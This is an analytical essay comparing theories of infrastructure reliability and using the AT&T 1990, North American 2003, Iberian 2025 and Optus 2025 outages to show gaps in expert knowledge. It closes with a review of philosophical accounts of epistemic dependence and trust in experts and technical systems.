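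Schulman, Roe and colleagues (2004) argue in *High Reliability and the Management of Critical Infrastructures* that complexity and tight coupling can help operators. This is plausible for a grid, where having many connected power stations gives the control room more ways to replace a lost one. In his chart of technologies, Perrow placed power grids among the tightly coupled systems but rated their interactions as more predictable than those of a nuclear plant. Success in running a grid is therefore weaker evidence against his theory than success in running a reactor would be.

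Perrow's supporters could point to other figures from De Bruijne and van Eeten's work on California. Overloaded lines and breaches of operating limits showed that the grid was running closer to failure than before. Customers saw little change because operators were working harder to prevent outages. Whether this was a success depends on whether the risk of a very large blackout had grown, which a few years of records can't settle.

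Both theories are hard to test because the accidents are so rare. If a grid has a one-in-20 chance of a large blackout each year, it will still go 30 years without one about a fifth of the time. An observer might then credit good management when the operators were partly lucky. Each side can also explain away awkward cases. Perrow's supporters can say that a well-run system with no accidents will have one eventually, and the other side can say that a supposedly reliable organisation was not so reliable after all if it has an accident.

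A fair test would require researchers to rate complexity, coupling and management before they knew which systems had failed. The results would support Perrow if complex, tightly coupled systems had more serious accidents than other equally well-run systems, and those accidents came from unforeseen combinations of small faults. They would support the high-reliability school if well-run organisations had far fewer serious accidents than others using the same technology, and badly run ones had fewer after adopting their methods. The original Berkeley studies could not make that comparison because they started with organisations that already seemed to succeed.

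Researchers would also have to decide where a system ends. *Organizing for Reliability* acknowledges that the Berkeley group may have solved the wrong problem by studying units of a larger organisation, such as one ship in a naval task force. In a chapter of the same book, Schulman and Roe argue that reliability is increasingly a property of a network of organisations rather than any one of them. Observing a grid's control room is therefore not enough, because its success also depends on relay settings, network models and maintenance notices from other companies.

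Counting only small failures could also give the wrong answer. Seth Blumsack, who studies energy systems at Penn State, argues in the Christian Science Monitor's *How complexity science can help keep the lights on* that when each utility concentrates on preventing local outages, large cascades may become more likely. He compares this to putting out every small forest fire, which lets fuel build up for a bigger one. The comparison doesn't prove that grids behave like forests, but if he is right, a company's day-to-day reliability could improve while the risk of a regional blackout grew, and its operators would not learn of the danger from direct experience.

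## What four large outages showed about expert knowledge

A large outage tests experts' understanding of a system more severely than an ordinary shift does. Investigators can often use logs and recorded phone calls to compare what operators believed at the time with what the equipment was doing. The four outages below affected two phone networks and two power grids.

### AT&T's long-distance network, January 1990

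In 1990 AT&T carried more than 70 percent of long-distance calls in the United States through 114 large computerised switches. A switch with an internal problem could stop taking calls, reset itself in four to six seconds and start taking calls again without callers noticing.

At about 2:30 pm on Monday 15 January, a switch in New York had a minor hardware fault. According to AT&T's official account, which Kemp (1990) posted to an online forum for telephone specialists in *AT&T Crash Statement*, the switch signalled neighbouring switches to stop sending it new calls, and they recorded it as out of service. A few seconds later, it began sending them calls again.

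Before mid-December, a recovered switch sent a separate message to signal its return. Telephone World's *The Crash of the AT&T Network in 1990* reproduces an explanation by Larry Seese, AT&T's director of technology development. He said new software had removed this step to save time, so that the first call from a recovered switch also served as the signal.

The new software contained a mistake that left a switch vulnerable for several seconds while it updated its record of New York. If two call messages from New York arrived less than a hundredth of a second apart during that time, they damaged data in the processor handling them. The processor shut down to reset, and an identical spare took over. Another close pair of messages could then disable the spare and cut the switch off. When that switch recovered, it sent out its own calls, which disabled other switches in the same way.

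*All Circuits are Busy Now* (Burke, 1995), a student paper based on books and press reports, traces the mistake to one misplaced "break", an instruction that makes a program leave a block of code. Here, it made the program leave a larger block than it should have, so the program skipped the step that prepared it to store the message correctly and wrote over other data.

Close pairs of messages become much more common as traffic grows. Suppose a switch is vulnerable for four seconds and messages arrive at random, averaging ten a second. About 40 messages will arrive, each with roughly a 10 percent chance that another follows within a hundredth of a second, so there will be about four close pairs. At one message a second, there will be only 0.04 close pairs on average, and about 24 out of 25 tests would miss the mistake. This may be why AT&T's laboratory tests did not reveal it.

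The engineers saw the trouble at once because warnings spread across a wall of 72 screens in the operations centre. They first tried their standard procedures, which had always worked before. When these failed, they realised the problem was new and tried to infer its cause from the messages passing between switches. They reduced the number of messages by suspending signalling traffic on the network's backup links. This steadied the network, and they cleared the last link at 11:30 pm. By then the network had blocked more than 50 million calls, according to Burke.

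The engineers therefore restored the service before they could explain the failure. On Tuesday they removed the December update, then searched it for the mistake and reproduced the failure in a laboratory. AT&T's own staff found the cause, and a trade magazine printed Seese's explanation on 22 January, a week after the outage. The Los Angeles Times' *Phone Failure Prompts Calls for Regulations* shows that more than a year later the federal regulator was still only proposing to make phone companies report their failures.

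### The North American blackout, August 2003

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario lost power. The blackout began in northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron. The times below come from the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

| Time | Event | What FirstEnergy's operators knew |
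|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm software stops working | No sign that they noticed |
| 14:41 and 14:54 | The computer running the alarms fails, then its backup | Support staff receive automatic messages but don't tell the operators |
| 15:05 | A first high-voltage line touches a tree and disconnects | No alarm |
| 15:32 | A second line does the same | No alarm |
| 15:41 | A third line does the same | No alarm |
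| 15:42 | An operator reports the computer trouble to support staff | They begin to suspect that their own grid is failing |
| 16:05:57 | A fourth line disconnects on overload and the wider cascade begins | Too late to prevent it |

The task force calculated that just before the first line disconnected, the grid could have survived the loss of any one of more than 800 components. The line was carrying only 44 percent of its rated load, and it failed because FirstEnergy had let a tree grow too tall. Without that line, the grid no longer met the N-1 criterion. Under the rules, operators had 30 minutes to correct this, but the second line failed after 26.

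FirstEnergy's operators took the absence of alarms to mean that no lines had failed. They were more mistaken about their tools than about electricity. The rest of the computer system was still collecting correct measurements, so they could have found the failed lines by checking one screen after another, but they saw no reason to look. Staff told investigators that the alarm software had failed before, though not in this way. Even so, the company had no alarm to warn operators if the alarm software failed.

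Other people tried to warn FirstEnergy's operators. American Electric Power (AEP), a neighbouring company, rang at 14:32 to report that a line the two companies shared had briefly disconnected. The operator had seen no alarm and did not pursue it. AEP rang again at 15:19 and got the same answer. Power stations and another FirstEnergy control centre then called about strange readings. At 15:56, when all three lines were out, someone in the control room still thought AEP "must have lost some major stuff".

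FirstEnergy's computer support staff knew that computers had failed but not that the alarms had frozen. They restarted the main computer at 15:08 and thought they had fixed it. The alarms were still frozen, and nobody asked the operators to check.

Another organisation, the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), was supposed to monitor FirstEnergy's grid and those of its neighbours. The state estimator that MISO used to judge the grid's condition was effectively out of use from 12:15 until 16:04, two minutes before the wider cascade. An analyst had turned off its automatic runs to fix a problem, forgot to turn them back on, and went to lunch. When a colleague restarted it, it failed again because it treated a disconnected line in southern Ohio as working.

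AEP saw more than FirstEnergy did but also misjudged the danger. At 15:35 it asked for a 350-megawatt cut in power trades, which the task force later calculated would have done little to relieve the overloaded line. Cutting off customers using 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05:57 could have prevented the blackout, which cut off 61,800 megawatts. But 1,500 megawatts was more than a fifth of the area's demand, and cutting that much would have been a hard decision for operators who didn't yet believe they had a problem.

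The US and Canadian governments set up the task force the next day, and it published its final report in April 2004. Meanwhile, the software's maker, GE Energy, worked with FirstEnergy and outside consultants to find the alarm fault. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) describes how the team searched about a million lines of code and could reproduce the failure only by slowing the program down. After about eight weeks, they found that two processes could write to the same data at once, within a window of milliseconds. This had corrupted the data and sent the alarm program into an endless loop.

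GE Energy had more than 100 customers for the system and said it had run for over three million hours without the fault appearing. GE Energy (2004) also objected to press accounts that blamed its software for the blackout. The objection is partly fair, since overgrown trees caused the lines to fail, but the software fault hid those failures from the people responsible for the lines.

### The Iberian blackout, April 2025

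Continental Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025, after the voltage rose too high. Voltage depends partly on reactive power, energy that flows back and forth between the grid and the electric and magnetic fields around its equipment. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby. Lightly loaded high-voltage lines supply reactive power, which raises the voltage.

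*Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a presentation by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes the events that led to the blackout. During the morning, power flows and voltages began to swing. The Spanish and French operators followed an agreed procedure that reduced the swings but also reduced the load on the lines, so the voltage rose. Because the voltage had been low during the swings, staff had disconnected some of the shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. At 12:32 about 58 percent of Spain's reactor capacity was connected, and staff had to switch on the rest by hand.

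At 12:32:57 generators producing 355 megawatts disconnected near Granada. Another 727 megawatts followed in Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 more in several provinces one second later. These plants had been absorbing reactive power, so each loss raised the voltage further and caused more plants to disconnect. By 12:33:19 the Iberian generators were falling out of step with those in the rest of Europe, and two seconds later the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected.

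Automatic equipment cut off customers to save the grid, but could not stop the collapse. Cutting off customers helps when generation is too low for demand. It also lightens the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage.

After the operators calmed the swings, the voltage was still within the permitted range, so they had some reason to think the grid was safe. But Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main lines, compared with 420 in Portugal, and this higher limit left little room before generators began to disconnect. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. Some conventional power stations absorbed less than they should have, and many generators had protection settings that did not match the rules or the needs of the grid. The operators' likely mistake was to expect more help from the generators than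 they got.

Digital Substation reports that power returned within 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal. On 12 May, ENTSO-E set up a panel to investigate the blackout, led by experts from the Austrian and Hungarian grid operators, which the blackout had not affected. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, the 49-member panel published the facts on 3 October and the causes on 20 March 2026, nearly 11 months after the event.

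Part of the delay came from missing data. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that the panel had great difficulty getting good data from several Spanish distribution companies and generators. The panel also had to estimate how many household solar panels had disconnected, using information from a single inverter manufacturer.

The panel was not wholly independent, since it included Red Eléctrica, which runs Spain's transmission grid. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* notes that Red Eléctrica denied wrongdoing. The panel did not try to decide who was liable, so its findings are stronger evidence of the physical sequence than of who was to blame.

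### The Optus emergency-call failure, September 2025

Shortly after midnight on 18 September 2025, Optus, Australia's second-largest phone company, began a routine upgrade of a firewall, which filters network traffic. For almost 14 hours afterwards, most calls to the emergency number, 000, failed in the affected part of the network. Optus commissioned a review from Kerry Schott, a business executive, and published it on 18 December.

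Schott found at least ten mistakes in the Optus outage and linked two deaths to it. According to RNZ (2025), Optus gave its contractor, Nokia, the wrong instructions, and Nokia chose a method that shut down key equipment without redirecting calls. Ordinary calls took another path through the network, but emergency calls did not. AAP's *Mistakes, gaps during deadly Optus triple zero outage* reports that Schott blamed a lack of care and failure to follow procedure.

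Optus staff could see that ordinary calls were getting through, which would have made the upgrade look successful. They wrongly assumed that emergency calls would get through too. Customers were the first to discover that they didn't. Ground News' *Australia's Optus September Outage Review Flags Urgent Protocol Gaps*, a summary of press coverage, reports that five people warned the company's call centre, which did not pass the warnings on.

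Waiting for complaints is a poor way to detect this kind of failure. About 450 of 605 attempts (75 percent) failed, with about one warning for every 90 failures. People in an emergency are more likely to look for another phone than to call customer service. An automatic count of failed emergency calls would have revealed the problem much sooner, since more than 30 attempts failed every hour on average.

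The review left open why so many phones failed to try another company's network, as they should when they can't reach the emergency services through their own. TelSoc, an Australian telecommunications society, describes this failure as a deeper problem than the faulty upgrade. One possible reason for it is that Optus's masts were still working, so the phones did not detect that they needed to switch.

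Optus chose and paid its reviewer, Schott, which is a reason for caution, though the findings were unfavorable to the company. ChannelNews' *Optus Outsourcing Blamed For Loss of Control In Deadly Triple Zero Outage* reports Schott's conclusion that Optus had lost effective control of its network operations after moving critical work to outside firms. The communications regulator and the Australian Senate were conducting their own inquiries.

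### Three gaps in knowledge

The table compares the four cases. For Iberia and Optus, the operators' beliefs are inferences from what they did and could see.

| Outage | What operators believed | What they missed | Time to a published explanation | Who established the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T, 1990 | Resetting a faulty switch protects the rest | Recovering switches were disabling others | 1 week | The company's engineers |
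| North America, 2003 | No alarms means no failed lines | The alarms had stopped | Nearly 8 months | A two-government task force, with the software's maker |
| Iberia, 2025 | Voltage within limits is safe | Generators were close to disconnecting | Nearly 11 months | A panel of grid operators and regulators |
| Optus, 2025 | The upgrade had worked | Emergency calls were failing | 3 months | A reviewer the company hired |

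In all four outages the operators believed something false, but they lacked the right knowledge for different reasons. Sometimes nobody has the knowledge, which can be called a discovery gap. In a communication gap, somebody has it, but the person who has to decide does not. In a visibility gap, experts understand the mechanism but can't see it happening in time to act.

AT&T had a discovery gap. Engineers could read the faulty program, but nobody had noticed the mistake before the network failed, so operators had no one to ask. The outage also fits Perrow's idea of a normal accident, since an unforeseen interaction made a minor hardware fault serious.

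FirstEnergy mainly had a communication gap. AEP knew that the shared line had disconnected, and FirstEnergy's support staff knew that two computers had failed. There was also a discovery gap, because nobody knew about the fault in the alarm software. But the operators could have responded without understanding the fault. If they had known at 14:54 that the alarms had stopped, they would have had more than an hour to check their grid by other means and cut off customers if necessary.

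Optus also had a communication gap, because customers told its call centre that emergency calls were failing and the call centre did not tell the engineers. Schott found that staff had departed from existing procedures, so the company can't blame a mechanism that nobody could have known about. The failure of some phones to switch networks may be a separate discovery gap.

Iberia is the hardest case to classify, but a visibility gap describes it best. Operators could not see how close hundreds of separate plants were to disconnecting, and only 24 seconds passed between the first large loss and the separation from France. Engineers already knew that losing generators that absorb reactive power raises the voltage, and the people who wrote the rules knew that many solar plants did not respond to voltage. There is also some evidence of a discovery gap, because ENTSO-E describes the blackout as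 the first of its kind and nobody seems to have worked out beforehand how the known weaknesses would combine.

Closing one gap in knowledge may not close another. A better rule for passing phone calls on would have helped Optus and FirstEnergy, but AT&T's engineers would still not have known about the misplaced instruction. In Spain, even an operator who fully understood the danger could not have switched on the remaining reactors by hand in 24 seconds.

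### Are outages a fair sample?

Experts' mistakes dominate outage reports partly because investigators rarely write long reports about days when the experts were right. Suppose neighbouring companies ring control rooms 1,000 times a year to report failed lines that don't appear on the operators' screens, and the screens are right 990 times. An operator who always believes the screen will be wrong ten times. If investigators study only those ten cases, trusting the screen will look reckless even though it is sensible.

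This is a good reason not to judge FirstEnergy's operators harshly for dismissing AEP's first call. AEP's own staff briefly treated some of their evidence as a "fluke". But dismissing the calls became harder to excuse as they continued, because a neighbouring company, a nuclear power station and another control centre were unlikely to all be wrong at once.

Engineers also analyse disturbances to the main grid in which customers may keep their power, such as a 2007 event that disconnected nine generators with a total output of 4,457 megawatts (IEEE Power & Energy Magazine, 2023). Including these cases makes the sample less biased, but it still leaves out the days when nothing went wrong. To find out how accurate operators' mental models usually are, researchers could choose shifts at random, ask the operators which lines are out of service or close to their limits, and compare the answers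 with measurements.

Hindsight is a separate problem, because a reader who knows that a tree touched the first line in Ohio at 15:05 can easily pick out the phone calls that mattered and forget that operators heard them among many others. The records can also be misleading. One operator's log includes the loss of alarms at 14:14, but the task force could not tell whether he wrote the entry then or added it later, so it does not prove he knew at the time.

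The causes were less obvious at the time than the reports make them seem. In 1990 some police and phone-company security staff suspected hackers, as HackerNoon's *Crashing the System* recounts. In 2003 some people speculated that the Blaster computer worm, which had begun spreading three days before the blackout, was involved. The 2025 outage in Spain raised doubts about the country's dependence on renewable energy. The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026) reports that the panel found a combination of causes. One was the way many renewable plants handled reactive power, so the suspicion about renewables was partly right.

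Investigators with plenty of time also changed their minds. After publishing an interim report in November 2003, the task force added one of its four main groups of causes, FirstEnergy's failure to understand how vulnerable the Cleveland and Akron area was to unstable voltage. NERC dropped two of the rule violations it had listed in the interim report and added three others.

A single outage is enough to show that something can happen. AT&T's shows that the engineers who built and tested a system may not know how it can fail, even when they can read its program. FirstEnergy's shows that a company can have correct measurements in its computers while its operators believe something false. Four outages can't show how often experts are wrong, or whether phone engineers understand their systems better than grid operators do. They are also a poor guide to which gap in knowledge is most common,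 since people who choose large, well-documented failures tend to pick unusual ones.

The order of events is also fairly safe from both objections, because it comes from dated records and doesn't depend on how often outages happen. It shows that experts can know enough to restart a system without yet knowing why it stopped. AT&T had its network working again a week before the public explanation appeared, and Spain had its power back more than ten months before the panel published the causes.

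## Whether it is rational to rely on what one cannot check

A householder who switches on a kettle relies on relay settings, a demand forecast and the training of control-room staff, none of which she has checked or could check. According to a common ideal of rationality, people should think for themselves instead of taking such things on someone's word. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, finds this ideal in Descartes and Kant, and argues that following it everywhere would make a person's beliefs less rational.

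### Hardwig's argument

Epistemic dependence is holding a belief because someone else has the evidence for it. Suppose an engineer tells the householder that a transformer at her local substation needs replacing. He has tested its oil and found acetylene, a gas that forms when electricity arcs inside the tank. She has not tested the oil, doesn't know how to, and would not understand the results. Hardwig's argument applies to her as follows.

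1. She has good reasons to believe that the engineer has good reasons to believe that the transformer needs replacing.
2. Anyone who has good reasons to believe that another person has good reasons to believe something has good reasons to believe it too.
3. Therefore, she has good reasons to believe that the transformer needs replacing.

A woman who accepts an engineer's advice to replace a transformer has reasons that concern the engineer, for example that he has done the tests and knows how to interpret them. Hardwig does not count these reasons as evidence about the transformer, because hearing about the tests does not strengthen the case for replacing it. If she relies on a neighbour who relies on the engineer, somebody in the chain must still have tested the oil. Hardwig accepts that other philosophers may use the word "evidence" more broadly, and thinks the difference matters little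 as long as they agree that her reasons depend on the engineer's.

Hardwig defends the second premise by considering what would follow if it were false. People in a complex society collectively know far more than any one of them could learn. If it were irrational to believe things on an expert's authority, then the more a society knew, the less rational its members' beliefs would be. This is good reason to think that some beliefs held on authority are rational, but it doesn't show which ones.

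Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper on short-lived "charmed" particles, which had 99 authors. William Bugg, one of the 99, told him that building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data perhaps 50 more. Five groups then examined over two million pictures and measured 300,000 events to find the 47 they were looking for. Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. All of them were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the results had required it. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither the experimentalists nor the theorists could have built the equipment.

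No one could have done all this alone, and trying would have been pointless because Bugg expected another team to produce considerably better results within three years. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the team knows the result and no single member does, and he leaves readers to choose.

Grid operators' knowledge that the grid could survive losing any one line resembles the physicists' result, since it combines measurements, a network model and software that different people vouch for. But the 2003 blackout shows why it can be hard to say that a group knows something. FirstEnergy's computers held the correct measurements, yet it would be odd to say that the company knew its lines had failed while its operators believed they had not. A group can plausibly know something only if its members pass on what they find to whoever needs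 it. The physicists did this when they met to argue about the draft of their paper.

### Is this only faith?

One could object that the householder is taking the engineer's word on faith. She can't assess his reasons, so her position may seem no better than that of someone who believes a fortune-teller.

Hardwig argues that a layperson who trusts an engineer about transformers has more than mere faith, because she has reasons to think he has investigated properly. She could study transformers until she no longer needed him, but she couldn't do the same for medicine, law and everything else she has beliefs about. If she insisted on using her own judgement in all of them, most of her beliefs would be crude and untested.

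This is a good reply if she has reasons to think well of the engineer. However, Hardwig also says that a person who can't tell why an expert's reasons are good can't determine whether he is an expert. She might expose an obvious fraud by asking good questions. She could also ask other engineers about him, but then she would be relying on them. The argument is weakest at its first premise, because it is unclear how she could get good reasons to believe that the engineer has good reasons.

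Hardwig allows a layperson to reject an engineer's opinion if she has grounds to think he is lying, covering for colleagues or biased by his own interests. These suspicions matter more to her than to other engineers, who can check his argument directly. If experts disagree and she can't tell which are better, Hardwig thinks she must either suspend judgement or accept that her choice has no rational basis.

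### How a novice can choose between experts

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman is more optimistic. He says Hardwig makes trust in experts "blind", a word from one of Hardwig's later papers. This is partly unfair to the 1985 argument, which requires the householder to have good reasons for her trust. But Hardwig says little about where she would get them.

Goldman asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. A novice, in his sense, either has no opinions about the subject or isn't confident enough in them to use them to judge the experts. Suppose the grid operator says a region needs a new overhead line, while a consultant working for local campaigners says upgrading the old one would be enough. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might help a householder decide whom to believe.

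| Kind of evidence | What she may have about the grid operator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | Published plans and public meetings | She can't judge the calculations |
| Agreement from other experts | Statements by other engineers | They may all use the operator's data |
| Appraisals by other experts, including qualifications | Engineers' degrees and the regulator's opinion | She has to rely on whoever made the appraisal |
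| Interests and biases | Information about who would profit from the line | Both sides may have something to gain |
| Track record | Years of mostly uninterrupted electricity | It may not cover the question in dispute |

The householder can learn something from a debate even if she can't follow the technical points. If the operator's engineer answers every objection and the consultant never does, Goldman thinks the householder may reasonably take this as a sign that the engineer knows more. Quick and confident answers are a weaker sign, because people can learn to give them without knowing the subject.

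Agreement among experts is useful only if they are at least partly independent. Goldman shows this with probabilities. When a second expert agrees with the first, the odds that a claim is true should be multiplied by

P(second agrees | first believes it and it is true) / P(second agrees | first believes it and it is false)

Suppose the householder thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that each expert is right 80 percent of the time. One expert's support raises the odds that the claim is true to 4 to 1, or 80 percent. A second expert who reached the same view independently multiplies the odds by four again, to 16 to 1, or about 94 percent. But if the second expert repeats whatever the first one says, he would agree whether the claim was true or false, so the odds stay at 4 to 1. Ten engineers who all take their demand forecast from the operator therefore provide weaker evidence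 than ten who made their own.

In *When experts disagree*, David Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad way to decide, but argues that their agreement can have some value even when they haven't formed their views independently. He may be right, because followers sometimes choose carefully whom to follow. If an engineer adopts a colleague's forecasts because they have come true for ten years, her agreement gives a householder a reason to trust the colleague's forecasts.

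Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the reports funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. Some of the gap might exist because companies pay for studies of their most promising drugs, but it is large enough to give a reader reason to ask who paid. In the dispute over the new line, however, the company that would build it expects to earn money from it, and the campaigners don't want pylons near their homes, so comparing interests may not help a reader decide which side to trust.

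Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. He argues that she can judge them without being an expert, because anybody can later check some answers that only experts can work out today. For example, few people could predict whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether one happens. Similarly, a driver who can't diagnose a fault in her car can tell whether it runs after the repair. If an expert repeatedly picks the right answer from many possible ones, luck is an unlikely explanation. The novice can then give some credit to people that expert has trained or recommends.

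The householder has an excellent track record to support her expectation that the power will be on tomorrow. If her house has been without electricity for two hours in the past ten years, it has had power for more than 99.99 percent of that time. That record is much weaker evidence that the operator is right about whether the region needs a new line, because she has not seen whether its earlier predictions about new lines came true. It also doesn't show how close the grid has come to failing. At lunchtime on 14 August 2003, FirstEnergy's customers had good reason to expect power that evening, but a major blackout began that afternoon.

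*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues for giving up on Goldman's problem because novices are unlikely to move reliably from uncertainty to a better justified judgement. This seems right about many disputes over new power lines, where each kind of evidence is weak or points both ways. But the householder can suspend judgement about the line and still be justified in expecting her kettle to work tomorrow, because she has ten years of her own experience and probably no expert says it won't.

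### Can a blackout betray anyone?

Hardwig and Goldman mainly ask what people should believe. Other writers ask what attitude people take towards the things and people they rely on, and whether a failure wrongs them or only disappoints them.

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier defines trust as reliance on another person's good will. If somebody has poisoned food in a local shop, people may have to keep buying food there, and may rely on security guards to frighten off the poisoner without trusting the poisoner. Kant's neighbours are said to have set their clocks by his daily routine. Baier remarks that if he had slept in, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down.

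On Baier's account, the people who run the grid can betray someone, but the grid itself can't, because it has no will, good or bad. A man who uses a breathing machine at home may trust his network company to warn him before it cuts the power for repairs. The company betrays his trust if it doesn't bother to warn him, but nobody has betrayed him if a storm brings down the line.

However, a company can wrong people without betraying their trust. FirstEnergy let trees grow too close to its lines, and many people who lost power in the 2003 blackout lived in other states and had probably never heard of the company. They could hardly have trusted it, but they could still complain that it had been careless with something they needed. Baier's distinction shows when a blackout is a betrayal, but whether it wrongs anyone also depends on what the company owed them.

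The sociologist Anthony Giddens, in *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990), uses a broader idea of trust, in which people can trust a system through faith in technical principles they don't know, just as they can trust a person through faith in that person's honesty or love. For example, he walks upstairs at home without fear although he knows very little about how architects and builders make a house stand up. He calls systems that depend on such specialist knowledge "expert systems", and he calls these and money "abstract systems". People who rely on a system still need to trust other people, but mainly to operate it properly.

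A householder can therefore trust the grid itself, in Giddens's sense of trust. A failure may show that her faith in the technical knowledge was misplaced, even if nobody acted badly. AT&T's 1990 outage was arguably such a failure, since nobody had noticed the mistake in the program. At Optus, by contrast, staff did not follow procedures, so customers could blame people as well as the system.

Giddens calls the places where the public meets representatives of an abstract system "access points". An airline passenger can't inspect the engines but can see that the cabin crew are calm, which Giddens thinks is probably as reassuring as safety statistics. Staff usually keep much of what they do out of sight, partly because people might trust them less if they saw how often mistakes and luck affected their work.

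The grid has few access points, and a customer may meet only a call-centre worker or the engineer who reconnects her supply. Their manner may affect how much she trusts the grid, but it's poor evidence of whether the relays are set correctly. Giddens also suggests that schools teach children to respect technical knowledge by starting with principles that seem beyond doubt and leaving the controversies until later. This too may explain why people trust expert systems, but it doesn't give them a good reason to.

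In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that to trust something is to rely on it without questioning its reliability. A climber who trusts her rope climbs without wondering whether it will hold. People need this attitude because they don't have time to question everything, but it leaves them very vulnerable when something they have stopped questioning fails.

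Nguyen thinks a phone can betray its owner in the way that her memory can, because she has made it part of how she thinks and acts. When it fails, a part of her has let her down. This happens to a traveller whose phone battery dies when her only train ticket is on it. The grid could betray a householder in the same sense, even if a storm caused the blackout and nobody was at fault.

Baier and Nguyen mean different things by betrayal, so they disagree less than it seems. In Baier's sense, somebody has failed to show the good will that another person counted on, so it makes sense to demand an apology. Nguyen's sense also covers failures like a lapse of memory, for which nobody owes the householder an apology. If the network company ignored a warning about the line, though, she could be betrayed in both senses.

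### When nobody can follow the calculation

Hardwig's chains of reliance end with somebody who has the evidence, but some calculations are too long for anyone to check. Humphreys calls a process essentially opaque to people if their nature makes it impossible for them to know all of its relevant elements. His main example is computer simulation. Simulating a power grid in the seconds after a fault may involve billions of arithmetical steps. An engineer who checked one step a second without stopping would need almost 32 years to check the first billion.

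In *Grounds for trust*, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argue that a belief based on a simulation is justified if the simulation is reliable, whether or not anyone can follow its steps. Their view, computational reliabilism, adapts Goldman's older theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning roughly one that produces mostly true beliefs.

Durán and Formanek give four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable. Engineers can check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements. They can test whether the results hold when the model's assumptions change. They can also look at the successes and failures of earlier simulations. Finally, they can draw on expert knowledge of the subject.

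People can gather some of this evidence without knowing what happens inside the process. Someone can test a sealed thermometer in melting ice and boiling water without knowing what it contains, and grid engineers can compare a program's predictions with what happened after real faults. In both cases they have another way to find out the right answer, as does Goldman's novice when she waits to see whether the eclipse occurs.

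But engineers most need simulations when they have no other way to find something out, such as the effects of a fault that has never happened. A good record with ordinary faults supports the simulation's result only if the program works as well in the new case. To judge whether it does, engineers need to know something about its equations, code and assumptions. Two of Durán and Formanek's sources, checking the program and expert knowledge, provide this. Their theory therefore shows that nobody has to inspect every step, but not that people can do without inspection.

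A related problem is deciding which process the record describes. Suppose a program has made 1,000 predictions. It was right in all 990 cases with normal voltage and wrong in all ten with unusually high voltage. Its overall record of 99 percent would dangerously mislead an operator who sees the voltage rising. Whether the program counts as reliable depends on whether the process is defined as "simulating the grid" or "simulating the grid at high voltage". Someone who knew only the overall record couldn't tell that voltage mattered.

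Computational reliabilism also allows a person to have a justified belief without knowing that the process is reliable. An operator might be justified in believing a program's forecast just because the program is reliable. A manager deciding whether to install the program still needs evidence of its reliability. Philosophers disagree about how far the theory can justify using opaque AI in medicine, where doctors face a similar decision.

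### Relying without a choice

A sceptic might reply that all these philosophers are looking for justifications, when people rely on such systems because they have no choice. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner describes people in technological societies as dependent on connected systems that none of them understands as a whole. The householder uses the grid because her heating, phone and job depend on it. She would use it whether or not it deserved her trust, so her use of it does not show that she trusts it or has good reasons to rely on it.

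There is good evidence that people rely on systems they do not fully trust. British respondents to the 2011–12 survey of power-line attitudes did not, on average, trust the grid operator much, although nearly all of them must have used its electricity. Baier points out that people can keep relying on something they no longer trust. Giddens argues that nobody can opt out of abstract systems completely, and that trust in them is largely a tacit acceptance of circumstances that leave few alternatives. People may drink bottled water to avoid fluoride, but hardly anyone refuses to have piped water at all.

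Sometimes other people's decisions remove the alternatives. British customers who prefer a copper landline, for instance, can't keep one after the analogue network closes, however good their reasons.

People who have no choice but to rely on a system can still have good reasons to rely on it, though the sceptic is right that reliance alone proves neither trust nor justification. Someone whose only way home is over a bridge may know that it has carried heavy lorries every day for thirty years. She would have to cross it even if she knew nothing about it, but her knowledge still justifies her belief that it will hold. In the same way, the householder's ten years of steady electricity supply are evidence that the power will be on tomorrow, whether or not she could live without it.

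Using the grid can also be rational for someone who doubts it. A person who thinks a power cut tonight has a one-in-three chance may still sensibly plug in her phone, because she loses nothing by trying. The sceptic's argument is strongest against people who treat such use as proof that the public believes the grid is reliable.

People can usually choose how much to rely on a system even when they can't stop using it. Suppose a household battery costs £80 a year and there is a one-in-ten chance each year of a power cut long enough to spoil frozen food. A family with £50 of food in the freezer has an expected loss of £5 a year, so the battery isn't worth buying for that purpose. A caterer with £5,000 of stock has an expected loss of £500 a year and should buy it. The family and the caterer can agree about how reliable the grid is and still have good reasons to rely on it to different degrees.

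Giddens similarly rejects the idea that trust in abstract systems is just passive dependence. Someone whose heating engineers keep failing to fix the boiler, for instance, may learn to do it herself. People's precautions are therefore better evidence of what they believe than their use of electricity is, though money and habit also affect which precautions they take.

Winner suggested a more drastic test of dependence, in which people disconnect a system for a while, or leave it unrepaired when it breaks down, and see what they can't do without it. A household could safely try this for an evening by switching off the power at the fuse box. It would learn which of its torches work and whether it can still cook, but not whether the local phone mast has a backup battery, because the mast would still have power.

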